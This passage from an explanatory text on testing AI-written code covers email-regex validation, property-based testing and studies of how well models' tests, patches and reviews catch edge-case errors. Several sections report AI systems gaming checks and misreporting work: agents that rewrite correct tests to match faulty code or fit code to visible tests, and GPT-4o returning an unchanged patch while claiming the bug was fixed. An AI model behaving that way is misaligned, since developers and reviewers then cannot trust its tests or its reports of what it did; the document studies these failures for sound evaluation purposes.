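Suppose a test uses random strings of 20 characters, with each character picked from the 95 printable ASCII characters. To match Pattern A, the common email regex examined earlier, a string needs exactly one @ sign, a dot somewhere after it, at least two letters and nothing else after the last dot, and only permitted characters elsewhere. About 1 string in 209,000 meets all these conditions. Any string that Pattern A wrongly accepts must meet them too, so p, the probability that a random string reveals a false acceptance, is at most about 1 in 209,000. A tester would need more than 600,000 random strings to have a 95% chance of finding one.

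False rejections are easier to find, because RFC 5321 allows more punctuation than Pattern A and doesn't require a dot in the domain. Even so, fewer than 1 in 440 random strings is a valid address, and most of the valid ones have no dot in the domain, so few sign-up forms need to accept them. Tessl lists using random strings for an email field among its "anti-patterns" because most of them are invalid.

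A better generator builds addresses from the grammar. This one follows the RFC 5321 rules for unquoted local parts and ordinary domains:

```
import random, string

LD = string.ascii_letters + string.digits
LOCAL = LD + "!#$%&'*+-/=?^_`{|}~"

def run(chars, low, high):
    return "".join(random.choices(chars, k=random.randint(low, high)))

def label():
    tail = run(LD + "-", 0, 6) + run(LD, 1, 1)
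    return run(LD, 1, 1) + random.choice(["", tail])

def address():
    local = ".".join(run(LOCAL, 1, 8) for _ in range(random.randint(1, 3)))
    domain = ".".join(label() for _ in range(random.randint(2, 4)))
    return local + "@" + domain
```

Every address the generator returns is valid, so a correct validator must accept them all. Checking a general rule like this on many generated inputs is called *property-based testing*. Pattern A rejects about 95% of these addresses, so the first one usually exposes an error. Many of the failures are uninteresting, though, because half of the addresses end in a one-character label, and no real top-level domain is that short. The file *test_emails.py* in Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, refers to a generator that picks from a list of top-level domains instead. With ordinary endings such as .com, Pattern A would still reject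 about three quarters of the addresses, because it leaves out 15 of the 19 legal punctuation marks.

Dubien (2024), who maintains fast-check, turned this kind of search into a puzzle in *Advent of PBT 2024 · Day 17*. In the story, Santa's elves get a "bulletproof" email regex from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, along with an assurance that any address it rejects is definitely unsuitable. The player has to find a valid address that the regex rejects. The documentation for fast-check lists a generator for email addresses, so the natural solution is to generate valid addresses until the regex rejects one. Because the puzzle is built around a bug, it is not evidence of how often Copilot makes such mistakes. It does show how property-based testing is useful, since a single counterexample refutes the assurance. Pattern A rejects many valid addresses, such as `!@a.io`.

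That example is short because property-based testing tools *shrink* their findings. After a failure, they try simpler versions of the input and report the simplest one that still fails. A developer can see what is wrong more easily with `!@a.io` than with an address of 40 random characters.

A test that generates valid addresses relies on its generator's definition of validity, which can be wrong. A commenter on Coding Horror's *Regex use vs. Regex abuse* gives a pattern that supposedly matches the address syntax of RFC 5321 and two related standards exactly. The pattern allows the same punctuation in the domain as in the local part, so it accepts `tkent@!!!!`, which RFC 5321 forbids. If a test suite used fast-check, which can generate strings from a regex, to produce addresses from this pattern, it would report errors in correct validators.

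A generator of valid addresses can't find false acceptances. To find those, the tester has to break one rule at a time in an otherwise plain address, for example by doubling a dot or starting a domain label with a hyphen. Pattern A rejects `!..b@example.com`, but only because of the exclamation mark, so this test would hide that the pattern accepts double dots.

Even then, the tests miss some errors. The generator above never produces a newline, so it can't find the problem with `$` in Python. Its local parts have at most 26 characters, so it can't find a missing length check either. To catch these errors, somebody has to know that the rule exists and write an input that tests it.

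### Tests written with and without the rules

Haeri and Ghelichi measured how much that knowledge matters. They used the 30 faulty drafts from their core tasks, the small functions such as `clamp` and `paginate` whose short requests left out some rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the tests without seeing the drafts. Except where noted in the table, it wrote as many tests for each task as the task had rules. A set of tests caught a draft if the draft failed at least one of them.

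| What the test writer was given | Faulty drafts caught |
|---|---|
| Short request | 0 of 30 |
| Short request, with an instruction to plan the tests first | 2 of 30 |
| Short request, twice as many tests | 3 of 30 |
| Short request, with an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| Full rules as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| Short request, property-based tests | 28 of 30 |
| Full rules as a list, one test per rule | 30 of 30 |

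The plain tests contained no invalid inputs, so for these errors p was 0 and doubling the number of tests hardly helped. All 48 core drafts passed them, although only 18 were correct. The "cover edges" tests missed 12 faulty drafts, so at most 60% of the drafts that passed were correct. These tests caught all six faulty drafts of `paginate`, where a page number below 1 is an obvious test, but only two of the six for `clamp`, where the tester has to think of swapping the limits.

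A test writer who knows a rule may still not write a test that triggers the error. The paragraph version missed three drafts, all from the task of splitting a sum of money. In each case, the test writer had the relevant rule but wrote no test that exposed the missing check. The list version avoided this by requiring a test for each rule. It can still fail if the test writer picks the wrong input, as in the earlier `chunk` example, where a test with size 0 missed an error at size −1.

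Property-based tests came close to the full result without any rules, so they are a good choice when nobody has written the rules down. They try large numbers of random inputs, including many invalid ones, and check statements such as "an invalid input raises an error".

Better tests also led to better repairs. After one round of repair, all 30 drafts caught by the rule-based tests were correct, compared with 11 of the 18 caught by the "cover edges" tests. Wrong tests can even lead to wrong repairs. In a later set of tasks, both kinds of test caught 40 of 42 faulty drafts. But the "cover edges" tests for `format_duration` were written without the rule about omitting zero units, so they expected "1h 0m 0s" instead of "1h", and none of the `format_duration` drafts they caught ended up correct.

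#### How far to trust the comparison

Haeri and Ghelichi wrote both the rules and the hidden tests that decide which drafts are faulty, which could favor tests based on the rules. They respond that the hidden tests are broader than the rules, and that rule-based tests caught only nine of 12 faulty drafts in their held-out set. They also repeated the experiment with functions from existing software as the oracle. For small functions from two machine-learning libraries, rule-based tests caught 90% of the faults and "cover edges" tests caught 40%, so the advantage isn't just a product of their own rules. It disappeared on HumanEval+, where the faults were mostly ordinary logic errors. There, the rule-based tests caught 13 of 22 and the "cover edges" tests caught 14.

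A more serious problem is that the paper's results are inconsistent. Haeri and Ghelichi repeated the comparison through another interface, the one GitHub Copilot uses in VS Code, with the same 30 drafts and the same test-writing model, Sonnet 4.6. This time the "cover edges" tests caught all 30, and the paper doesn't explain why. Chance is a very unlikely cause, because if each draft has a 60% chance of being caught, the probability of catching all 30 is less than one in a million. The paper also gives the false-alarm rate for these tests on this interface as 11% in one table and 0% in another.

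The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but its direction is more consistent. All six models that wrote tests through the second interface caught at least as many faulty drafts with the rules as without them. With the rules, the share of faulty drafts caught rose from 50% to 100% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 73% to 93% for GPT-4o-mini, a weak model. When each task is counted once, the improvement in final correctness is only marginally significant on the eight core tasks (p-value 0.06) but much clearer over all 18 tasks with incomplete requests (p-value 0.002).

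The comparison also leaves out the simplest use of the rules, which is to give them to the model that writes the code. The results on complete prompts suggest that this would prevent many of the errors. Tests based on the same rules would still help check whether the model had followed them.

### False alarms and the numeral IIII

Detection rates mean little without false-alarm rates, because a test suite that fails every program catches every faulty one. Haeri and Ghelichi report a false-alarm rate of 33% for "cover edges" tests and 0% for rule-based tests, but on three tasks outside the core set. All the wrong expectations concerned one input, `excel_column(0)`, so the 33% reflects one disputed case more than it reflects tests in general.

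Their experiments with existing software are stronger evidence. When Python's library functions served as the oracle, "cover edges" tests rejected correct code in 68% of the checks, while rule-based tests never did. With a library for comparing software versions, the "cover edges" tests caught every faulty draft but also rejected both correct ones. Those tests required an error for malformed version strings that the real library returns unchanged.

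Whether a failed test counts as a false alarm can depend on who wrote the rules. Two of the 15 sets of property-based tests rejected the trusted program for Roman numerals because they required an error for "IIII", while the program returns 4. The rules cover empty strings and invalid characters but not non-standard spellings, so Haeri and Ghelichi treat the requirement as an invention. The standard spelling of 4 is IV, and many programmers would want a parser to reject IIII. Others would want the parser to accept it because it appears on many clock faces. If the rules had required standard spelling, the same test would have exposed a bug in the trusted program.

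Email tests can also raise false alarms. A test that expects a validator to reject `a..b@example.com` is right under RFC 5321, but it fails correct code under the HTML rule, which allows the address. Before fixing the code or the test, the developer has to decide which standard applies.

### Rules that a model writes for itself

The rules that Sonnet 4.6 derived from the short requests might replace the ones that people wrote. Haeri and Ghelichi tested this through the second interface:

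| Basis of the tests | Faulty drafts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written by people | 100% | 0% |
| Rules derived by the model | 47% | 0% |
| Rules derived by the model, error conditions first | 100% | 33% |
| No rules, "cover edges" | 100% | 0% |

Tests based on the first set of derived rules missed every faulty draft of `clamp` and the Roman-numeral parser. Putting error conditions first fixed this, but the model's false rule about capitals in Roman numerals led to a test that rejected "iv", which the trusted program accepts.

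On this interface, the simple instruction to cover edge cases did at least as well as either set of derived rules. Deriving rules first is therefore hard to recommend, unless a person checks them before the model writes tests from them. The check needn't take long, since the core tasks average fewer than five rules each, and Haeri and Ghelichi found that a person would need to add or correct only five rules across all eight tasks.

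Including error rules matters more than having a long list. When the testers received a single rule per task, they caught 70% of the faults if it was an error rule and none if it was the first rule in the original order. Wrong rules have different effects from missing ones. Removing the validation rules cut detection on the core drafts from 30 to 6, but the remaining tests were still accurate. Adding a rule that approved the faulty behaviour left detection at 30, but 15 of 87 tests then expected the wrong result.

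### Coverage and mutation scores

Programmers often judge tests by *statement coverage*, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute, or by *branch coverage*, the share of possible decision outcomes that they exercise. Neither measure can reveal that a check is missing. The one-line draft of `clamp` has a single statement and no branches, so the call `clamp(5, 0, 10)` achieves full coverage while leaving swapped limits untested. Similarly, a single test with `jane.doe@example.com` executes all of an email validator that makes one regex call.

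*Mutation testing* is more demanding. A tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing `max` with `min`, and counts how many of the changed versions, or *mutants*, the tests catch. For a regex, this can require tests of individual characters. If a mutant of Pattern A lacks the percent sign before the @, only an address with a percent sign there can expose it. But mutants of a program with a missing check usually lack the check too, so catching every mutant doesn't show that the program is complete.

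In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) tested these measures on code from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models wrote 233,300 Python programs, about half of them from deliberately defective descriptions. Of all the programs, 73,785 behaved differently from a reference solution. The researchers kept only the hardest fault for each task and model, which left 6,066. For each fault, they drew tests at random from a generated pool and kept only those that raised the chosen score, stopping when the score matched that of the whole pool.

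| Measure | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | about 1% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | about 2% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | about 2% |

A test *triggers* a fault if its input makes the faulty program's output differ from the reference solution's. It *detects* the fault if it also expects something other than the faulty output. Tests triggered about a third of the faults, which means that many had the right input, but their expected results were almost always wrong. None of the measures used to choose tests was clearly the best, and choosing tests with them was little better than choosing at random.

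These percentages apply only to unusually difficult faults, because the researchers had removed 43,272 easier ones. About 16% of all the faults were so obvious that more than 99% of the tests triggered them. Ordinary tests would catch a much larger share of a typical model's mistakes.

Hamidi and colleagues then hid the faulty code from the models and had them write new expected results from the task descriptions. Detection rose by an average of about 6.6 percentage points for the suites chosen by mutation score, and from 1% to 28.6% in the best case. It didn't change for the suites chosen by coverage, which the paper attributes to the test inputs staying the same. This is puzzling because the inputs in the mutation suites also stayed the same, and better expected results should help any suite that triggers faults. The average improvement is therefore less certain than the finding that expected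 results are the main weakness.

Haeri and Ghelichi found similar limits on a smaller scale. With Python library functions as the oracle, tests written to maximise coverage caught 37% of the faults, compared with 83% for "cover edges" tests and 100% for rule-based ones. Mutation scores were also misleading. Over ten tasks, the "cover edges" tests scored 95.9% and the rule-based tests 93.9%, even though the rule-based tests led to more correct programs. This is partly because wrong expectations can raise the score. A test that expects "1h 0m 0s" from `format_duration` fails on the correct program as well as on nearly every mutant.

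### Tests written after the code

A coding agent often writes a program and then writes tests for it in the same conversation. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared this order with writing the tests from the task description in a fresh conversation. They used the same five models and kept one fairly difficult faulty program per task. Tests written when the conversation already contained the request and the faulty program detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the description alone.

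Showing the test writer the code had a similar effect. Adding the faulty program to the description reduced detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Detection with both was only 1.9 points higher on average than with the code alone. The models seem to have assumed that the program's behavior was correct.

Extra reasoning and more tests didn't solve the problem. The researchers told the models to reason step by step, to summarise the code first, or to check their own tests, but in each case the tests detected fewer faults than those written from the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when told to check its work and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the smaller set found more faults. Nearly all the suites covered more than 90% of the statements, so coverage doesn't explain the difference either. Tests written from the description often triggered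 fewer faults than the others but detected more, which again suggests that the difference lies in the tests' expected results.

Haeri and Ghelichi found an even larger effect. When the test writer could see the faulty drafts, "cover edges" tests caught none of the 24, down from 7, while rule-based tests still caught all 24. A written rule such as "raise an error if lo is greater than hi" contradicts the faulty draft, so the test writer doesn't have to rely on the code alone.

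Different repair settings may also explain why detection was so much lower in the coverage study. Both studies generated tests with LLM-Plain, which automatically repairs the tests it writes. Konstantinou and colleagues limited the repairs to compilation errors, whereas the coverage study kept the default settings. If the default also changes failing tests to make them pass, it would turn many correct expectations into wrong ones. The two studies also selected their faults differently, so the repair setting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

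For an email validator, it is best to write the tests first, or at least in a separate conversation that contains the rules but not the regex. A test writer who sees Pattern A may assume that apostrophes are invalid because the pattern rejects them. Even in the better arrangement, the tests missed three quarters of these difficult faults, so written rules are still necessary when the tests come from a fresh conversation.

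### Suites and programs that fail together

The formula at the start of this section assumes that the inputs are independent, but separate test suites from the same model are not. Haeri and Ghelichi had Sonnet 4.6 write eight "cover edges" suites for each of six tasks based on published standards and common conventions. One suite caught 9 of the 29 faulty drafts, or 31%. If every suite had an independent 31% chance of catching each fault, eight suites would catch 95%. The first two caught 15 drafts, or 52%, and the other six caught no others. The suites kept missing the same cases, such as leading zeros in IPv4 addresses and durations with no unit. One suite based on the rules caught all 29.

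The same problem limits comparisons between programs. A developer without a trusted reference can ask for two drafts, run both on the same inputs and look for differences. This works only if the drafts don't make the same mistakes. Let θ be the chance that a draft fails on a particular task. Two separately generated drafts both fail on that task with probability θ². Averaged over many tasks, the chance of a double failure is

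mean(θ²) = (mean θ)² + variance(θ)

If every task were equally hard, the variance would be zero, and the chance that two drafts both fail would be the product of their failure rates. The more the tasks differ in difficulty, the more often the drafts fail together. In this sample, the core drafts from Haiku and Sonnet all failed on five tasks and all passed on three, so the failure rate θ is 1 for five tasks and 0 for three. The square of the mean, 0.625, is 0.391. Adding the variance of 0.234 gives a 0.625 chance that two drafts both fail, the same as the chance that one does.

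Comparing two programs can expose an error even when both are wrong, if their outputs differ. One common way to write `clamp` is `max(lo, min(x, hi))`, and another is `min(hi, max(lo, x))`. With swapped limits, as in `clamp(5, 10, 0)`, the first returns 10 and the second returns 0. Neither raises the required error, but a developer who sees the difference can tell that the case needs a rule. Two drafts of `paginate` that both rely on Python's list slicing will return the same wrong page, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

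This method works especially poorly for validators because they return only yes or no, so two validators that are both wrong about an address must agree. Patterns A and B disagree on five of the 13 addresses in the earlier table, and each disagreement reveals an error in one of them. On seven others, including `o'brien@example.com`, both are wrong, so comparing the patterns finds nothing.

Comparing drafts from different companies' models should help somewhat. Every Haiku and Sonnet draft was wrong on nine of the 12 core and held-out tasks, while half of GPT-5.3-codex's 36 drafts for the 12 tasks were correct, so at least nine of its 27 drafts for those nine tasks were correct. Pairing a Claude draft with a GPT-5.3-codex draft on these tasks would therefore match a wrong program with a correct one at least a third of the time. The developer would still need to find an input on which the two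 programs give different results, and then work out which program was right.

### Visible and hidden tests

Passing a test is weaker evidence that code is correct if the model had access to the test while writing the code. The model can fit the program to the visible examples without following the general rule. For example, the pattern `^(com|org|io)$` accepts three example endings and rejects all others. An agent that revises its code until the tests pass may do this without deliberate cheating, because each revision responds to a particular failure.

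Haeri and Ghelichi note that an agent allowed to edit its tests can rewrite a correct test to match faulty code. In their system, GPT-5.3-codex wrote its own tests and then revised code and tests together for up to three rounds. It produced correct programs 72% of the time, the same as with ordinary "cover edges" tests.

If a finished program passes 3,000 fresh inputs, a tester with a reliable way to check the results can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such inputs trigger an error. This reasoning fails if the model has already used those inputs to correct the program, because they are no longer an independent sample. The developer has to hold back some tests or generate new ones. For example, a model that sees a failing test for `o'brien@example.com` might allow apostrophes in general, or it might add an exception for that one address. A hidden test with `d'arcy@example.com`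 would reveal which change the model had made.

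## What repositories and reviewers show

Experiments measure errors on tasks that researchers picked. Public repositories contain code that people meant to use, so they could show how often edge-case errors get past a working developer, but a repository records an error only after someone has noticed it.

### Fixes that developers blamed on AI

A *commit* is a saved set of changes to a project, with a message that describes them. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, searched GitHub commit messages from January 2022 to October 2025 for fixes to AI-written code. A message had to contain a word for fixing, a word for a problem, a phrase such as "caused by", and the name of one of 17 AI tools, all close together. The search returned 914 commits, and two researchers read each one. They found that 485 were false matches, such as fixes for problems that an AI tool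 had found rather than caused. Another 131 were no longer accessible and 68 were duplicates, which left 230 genuine fixes.

The researchers also collected ChatGPT conversations that developers had linked from GitHub. They kept 299 of moderate length that contained both code and an apology from the model. In 453 of the 1,863 exchanges, the user or the model pointed out an error that was visible in the code. Interviews with 17 practitioners and three researchers who use AI coding tools added 185 passages about particular problems.

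Tufano and colleagues sorted these problems into 87 types. The table shows the types closest to edge cases and string validation and, for comparison, wrong algorithms.

| Type of problem | Commits | Conversations | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing edge-case handling | 13 | 25 | 6 |
| Inadequate error handling or defensive checks | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Incorrect conditional logic | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Regex or parsing error | 1 | 14 | 0 |
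| Wrong handling of encoded characters | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Incorrect algorithm | 7 | 54 | 10 |

The fix for a missing edge case in a commit is often a single added check for an absent value. In conversations, the user typically runs the code and reports an error, and the model then adds the check. When one user reported the error "firstBatch.items is not iterable", ChatGPT added a check that `items` exists and is a list.

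Missing edge cases make up about 6% of the problems in both commits and conversations. Wrong algorithms make up 12% in conversations but only 3% in commits. Tufano and colleagues say this is probably because developers rarely commit code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. The share of missing edge cases does not drop in this way, as one would expect of errors that are hard to see. The comparison is rough because all the conversations are with ChatGPT, while the commits involve many tools. Classifying the problems also took judgement, and when both readers of a commit gave it labels, they initially chose exactly the same ones only 40% of the time.

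Regex and parsing errors turned up 14 times in conversations and once in commits. In one conversation, ChatGPT wrote a regex to extract information from photographed receipts and patched it whenever a receipt had a line in a new format. The patches relied on guesses about which parts a line would contain, and some later caused crashes. Developers may catch most bad patterns before committing them, which would explain why only one appears among the commits. But faulty patterns may also go unnoticed after the commit, because a form that rejects `o'brien@example.com` doesn't crash, and its owner may never hear from the people who couldn't submit it.

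The researchers could identify a cause for 186 problems of all types. Incomplete requirements caused 43 and ambiguous ones 24, so at least 67 involved something the user hadn't made clear. In 24 cases the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 it lost track of a long conversation, which can mean dropping an earlier request. One developer had ChatGPT add a set of methods to a program, then asked it to cover more data types, and got back a version without the methods. Models may therefore break stated rules more often in long conversations than single-prompt experiments suggest.

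### Why the counts are not an error rate

A fix counts in this study only if somebody noticed the error, repaired it and blamed an AI tool in the commit message. If developers commit N pieces of AI-written code, the expected number of fixes is

N × e × d × a

where e is the share of pieces with an error, d the chance that somebody notices and fixes it, and a the chance that the message names an AI tool in words the search recognises. The study gives only the product, 230. If N were a million, 230 fixes would fit an error rate of 1% with 2.3% of the errors noticed and attributed. They would fit an error rate of 23% just as well, with 0.1% noticed and attributed.

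The chance d also differs between types of error. A syntax error stops the program at once, so somebody will notice it. An edge-case error may have no effect for months until the right input arrives, and even then it may only produce a wrong answer that nobody checks. Edge-case errors therefore probably make up a larger share of all errors than of the errors that developers fixed.

Repositories also lack the errors that developers or agents fix before committing. *Between the Commits* (2026) uses session transcripts to find such errors in a codebase that Claude wrote entirely. In four of the cases where the model generated code (3.8%), the code was wrong and was corrected before the commit. In another eight (7.6%), the error was in a test. These are small counts from one project, but they fit the experiments in which models wrote faulty expected results. The transcripts also can't reveal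 errors that no check exposed.

### Comparisons with human code

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written code in the same repositories. The researchers identified AI-written code through comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They matched it with human code of similar size and in the same language, from before the project's first known use of AI. A check of 100 functions that this method had classed as AI-written confirmed 87 of them.

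CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of defect, raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of the human-written code around it. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.52. The results varied by language, and AI-written C code had more alerts than human-written C code.

CodeQL is poorly suited to finding missing edge cases, however. The most common alerts in both groups concern unused code, such as a variable that is set but never read. CodeQL has no way to determine that `clamp` should raise an error when someone swaps the limits, so it doesn't report the missing check. Among the less common alerts, AI-written code had relatively more about exception handling, which is more closely related to edge-case errors.

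Mao and colleagues also followed the commits for 90 days. In the first week, AI-involved commits and human ones differed little. Over 30 and 90 days, the AI-involved commits needed more follow-up changes and were slightly more likely to need a fix. Edge-case errors would produce this delay because rare inputs take time to turn up, but unfinished features and changed requirements would too. Most of the extra work came from a small number of commits.

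A larger census points the other way. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), developers reverted 1.1% of the commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is 32% less often than they reverted human commits in the same projects. The census also looked at who had last changed a file before a person fixed a bug in it, and calculated

ratio = (share of human bug fixes that follow an AI commit) / (AI share of all commits)

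If agents wrote 20% of a project's commits and were the last to change the file before 15% of its bug fixes, the ratio would be 15% divided by 20%, or 0.75. The ratio was below 1 for all three agents in the census, across more than 60 million bug fixes. According to the census, this is evidence against the idea that AI commits systematically introduce more defects.

That evidence is weaker than its size suggests. The last commit to a file may not be the one that introduced the bug. The ratio also counts only fixes by people, but a developer who writes a file with an agent is likely to ask the same agent to repair it. Words for bug fixing appeared in 55.4% of Claude Code's commits, 1.32 times the human share. Developers may give agents more repair work, or agents may be repairing their own mistakes.

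Unlabelled AI code complicates all such comparisons. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) identifies AI-written commits in over 6,000 repositories from labels in the Git records. This is more reliable than guessing from style, but it misses code that a developer pasted from a chat window. If unlabelled AI code ends up in the human group, the two groups will look more alike than they are. Mao and colleagues reduced this problem by taking their human code from before each project's first known use of AI.

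### Generated patches in place of human commits

In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) generated AI-written code themselves instead of searching for it. They took 212 commits from eight open-source C projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. Of these commits, 187 fixed bugs and 25 added small features. For each one, the researchers gave a model the earlier version of the file, the name of the function, and the original commit message or a similar description. They then replaced the human version with the model's, ran the project's tests where possible, and had two doctoral students inspect every patch by hand.

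| Model | Patches tested | Passed the tests | Correct on inspection, out of 212 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 143 | 124 | 69 |
| Ministral3 (14 billion parameters) | 117 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-Coder (30 billion parameters) | 98 | 77 | 48 |

For GPT-4o, nine of the 69 correct patches are for Vsftpd, a file server that has no tests. That leaves at most 60 correct patches among the 124 that passed tests, so at least 64 of those, just over half, were wrong. The gap between passing tests and being correct is widest for FFmpeg. All 56 of the GPT-4o patches tested there passed, but the inspectors judged only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg patches correct.

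The main reason is that developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it. The old tests already passed while the bug was present, so a patch that changes nothing passes them too. GPT-4o returned 15 such patches. One was for an edge case in a hash table, a structure that stores values under keys. The program could crash if the table already contained an empty key and someone then used another key that belonged in the first slot. The human developer added a check for the empty key. GPT-4o's patch left the code unchanged, but its response described the problem as fixed.

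Other patches fixed only part of a bug. One function failed to release memory in two places, and GPT-4o corrected the first. A reviewer who read only the changed lines would see a sensible correction and could easily miss the second place.

Some of the counts are hard to reconcile. The inspectors classed 18 of GPT-4o's FFmpeg patches as impossible to compile, yet none of the 56 in the test run failed to compile. All or nearly all of the 18 would have to be among the 19 patches without tests. FFmpeg's test build may also have left out some of the files. Leaving FFmpeg aside, 68 of GPT-4o's patches passed the tests in the other six projects that had them, but at most 50 can be correct, so at least 18 wrong patches passed them.

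The study doesn't give an error rate for code in use either. Chong and colleagues chose commits that changed a single function, gave each model one attempt, and used models that were old or small by late 2026. No developer had accepted these patches, and many would never have reached a real repository because they didn't compile. The inspectors compared each patch with the human solution and traced how it handled the input that triggered the original bug, so they could have missed new errors on other inputs.

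For the same commits, the Clang static analyser, which looks for likely defects in C code, reported 61 issues in the human code and 159 in GPT-4o's. But 71 of GPT-4o's issues were undeclared names and syntax or similar errors, most of which a compiler would report at once. Without them, GPT-4o's code had 88 issues, compared with 61 in the human code. The category closest to a missing edge-case check is null dereferences, where a program uses a pointer without checking that it points to anything. The human code had 23 of these and GPT-4o's had 18.

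In one case, a new function was described as returning 0 if its input is not a JSON object, but the human developer's version returns −1. All three models wrote code to return 0, although none of their versions compiled.

### How people check a regex

Manual review still appears to be the main defence against such errors, although all 20 people whom Tufano and colleagues interviewed combine it with other checks. But 19 of them said that AI tools produce syntactically valid code with subtle bugs that are hard to spot by inspection. One developer's commit message read "Fix bugs introduced by Copilot (and my poor review skills)". These are people's impressions, and the researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts.

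Regexes are especially hard to check by reading. For *Regexes are Hard*, Michael, Donohue and colleagues (2023) surveyed 279 professional developers and interviewed 17 of them. One interviewee called regexes "illegible gibberish", and in one of the two surveys, 70% of respondents disagreed that regexes are more readable than other code.

Developers mostly check a pattern by trying it on strings. Some use websites such as regex101.com, which show matches as the user types. They make up inputs for simple problems or take them from real data, but they find it hard to imagine all the edge cases. One developer tested on production data and admitted that it couldn't cover everything. Another would "just kind of eyeball it" for code that only colleagues would use, and expect somebody else to test the edge cases. One participant mentioned property-based testing.

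These habits work well for finding errors on familiar strings. A developer who tries `jane.doe@example.com` and `not-an-email` will find that Pattern A, the common email regex, handles both correctly. The developer has to try an apostrophe or check the pattern against the full list of permitted punctuation to discover that it rejects apostrophes, because the error is missing characters and those present all look right.

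Developers can check a pattern less thoroughly when they trust its source. Some skipped part of their usual testing when they reused a pattern, and one considered a highly upvoted answer on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow more likely to cover edge cases. Others were more careful with public patterns than with their own. Michael and colleagues asked about patterns that people had written, so their results don't show how carefully developers check a model's regex. But a developer who accepts one is also reusing a pattern without having worked through its parts.

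One participant preferred a validation pattern that matches too little over one that matches too much, in order to keep bad data out. This preference may help explain why validators so often reject valid input.

Developers are even less likely to spot security faults. Only 38% of the respondents knew what ReDoS was, and many interviewees worried about a slow regex only if they noticed a delay. Snyk's reviewers recognised the exponential fault in Pattern B, but they work for a security company. Most of the surveyed developers would have had no reason to look for it.

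### What maintainers reject

Maintainers decide which changes enter a project, and they know many rules that the project's tests don't cover. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches as they normally would. The maintainers saw 296 patches from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They didn't know which patches came from a model.

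The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them, which shows how much reviewers' decisions vary. The maintainers also worked without the usual automated checks. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests.

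Many of the objections concerned style or project conventions. In other cases, the patch broke something else or didn't solve the problem, even though the tests had passed. The result therefore doesn't measure how often edge-case errors occur. METR also warns against reading it as a limit on what models can do, since the agents couldn't respond to feedback as human contributors usually can.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests. These covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Aggarwal and Hu found that 23% of the benchmark's tasks have tests that are too strict. The two findings may be compatible, because an overly strict test rejects a valid patch only if the patch violates the test's extra requirement, and 27 issues are too few for a precise estimate.

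#### FrontierCode

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tries to build maintainers' judgement into the grading. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes some criteria as *blockers*, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed one. Under the scoring in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a solution that fails any blocker gets 0, and any other solution gets a weighted score for all the criteria.

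Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the highest result in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At the benchmark's release in October, the best model was Claude Opus 5.5 with 45.5%, and the open model Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. These scores are averages, not the shares of solutions that a maintainer would accept. A failed solution gets 0 and no solution can get more than 100%, so the share that pass is at least as high as the average score. At most 50.9% of Fable 5.2's solutions therefore failed a blocker, and some of those failures will have been about design rather than wrong results.

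The new version puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which covers correctness rules that the prompt doesn't state but that an agent can infer from the prompt and the existing code. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. The thoroughness criteria leave out arbitrary choices, such as whether to write "1h" or "1h 0m 0s", so they come closer than most tests to measuring real errors on unstated rules. However, Fable 5.2's overall score of 49.1% combines these criteria with all the others, so it doesn't measure how often the model misses such a rule.

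FrontierCode also provides evidence about human code. While preparing the tasks, Cognition's people and automated tools often found subtle edge-case errors in the original solutions, which the projects had already accepted. The benchmark's reference solution differs from the original in 80% of the tasks, but not every difference corrects an error, so this isn't an error rate for human developers. The errors found do show that experienced maintainers can miss edge cases whether or not a model wrote the code.

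### Asking another model to review

Many of the interviewees in Tufano and colleagues' study ask a second model to review what the first one wrote. A reviewer of any kind needs two measurements, the share of errors it finds and the share of correct programs it wrongly objects to. Let f be the share of programs that are faulty, c the chance that the reviewer flags a faulty one, and w the chance that it flags a correct one. The share of its objections that are justified is then

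f × c / (f × c + (1 − f) × w)

Suppose 10% of programs are faulty, and a reviewer flags 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the correct ones. Out of 100 programs, it flags 8 of the 10 faulty ones and 18 of the 90 correct ones, so only 31% of its flags are justified. A developer who has to check 26 flags to find 8 faulty programs may stop reading them carefully.

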